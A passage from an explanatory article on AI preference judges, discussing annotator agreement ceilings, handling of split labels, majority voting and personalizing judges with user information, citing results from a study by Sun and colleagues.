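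0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A judge can thus agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having better taste. The story judge's 68.3% could be close to the ceiling or far below it, depending on how often screenwriters agree with one another. *Rewarding Creativity* acknowledges as a limitation that the judge reflects the preferences of its particular annotators. Four thousand more labels from the same screenwriters would teach it their taste more precisely, but wouldn't make it reflect other readers' preferences.

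Developers often remove examples that labelers disagree on, as Sun and colleagues did when they left ties out of their test. This gives cleaner labels but excludes close calls that will come up when the judge is in use.

Asking several people about each pair shows where opinion is split. With a 70–30 split, a vote among five people picks the majority's choice about 84% of the time. But the vote hides the disagreement, so it's worth keeping the individual answers and training the judge to predict the split. To measure only average agreement with a typical user, one label on each of many pairs gives a more precise estimate than five labels on each of a few, for the same budget.

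Another option is to tell the judge what the particular user wants. This made Gemini 3 Flash almost always right on Personalized RewardBench. The shopping judge gets some of this information from each shopper's history. In the last stage of training, Sun and colleagues added 135 hard examples in which both responses met the shopper's stated requirements and differed only in unstated preferences, such as material or brand. This raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.1 points more than continuing the ordinary training did.
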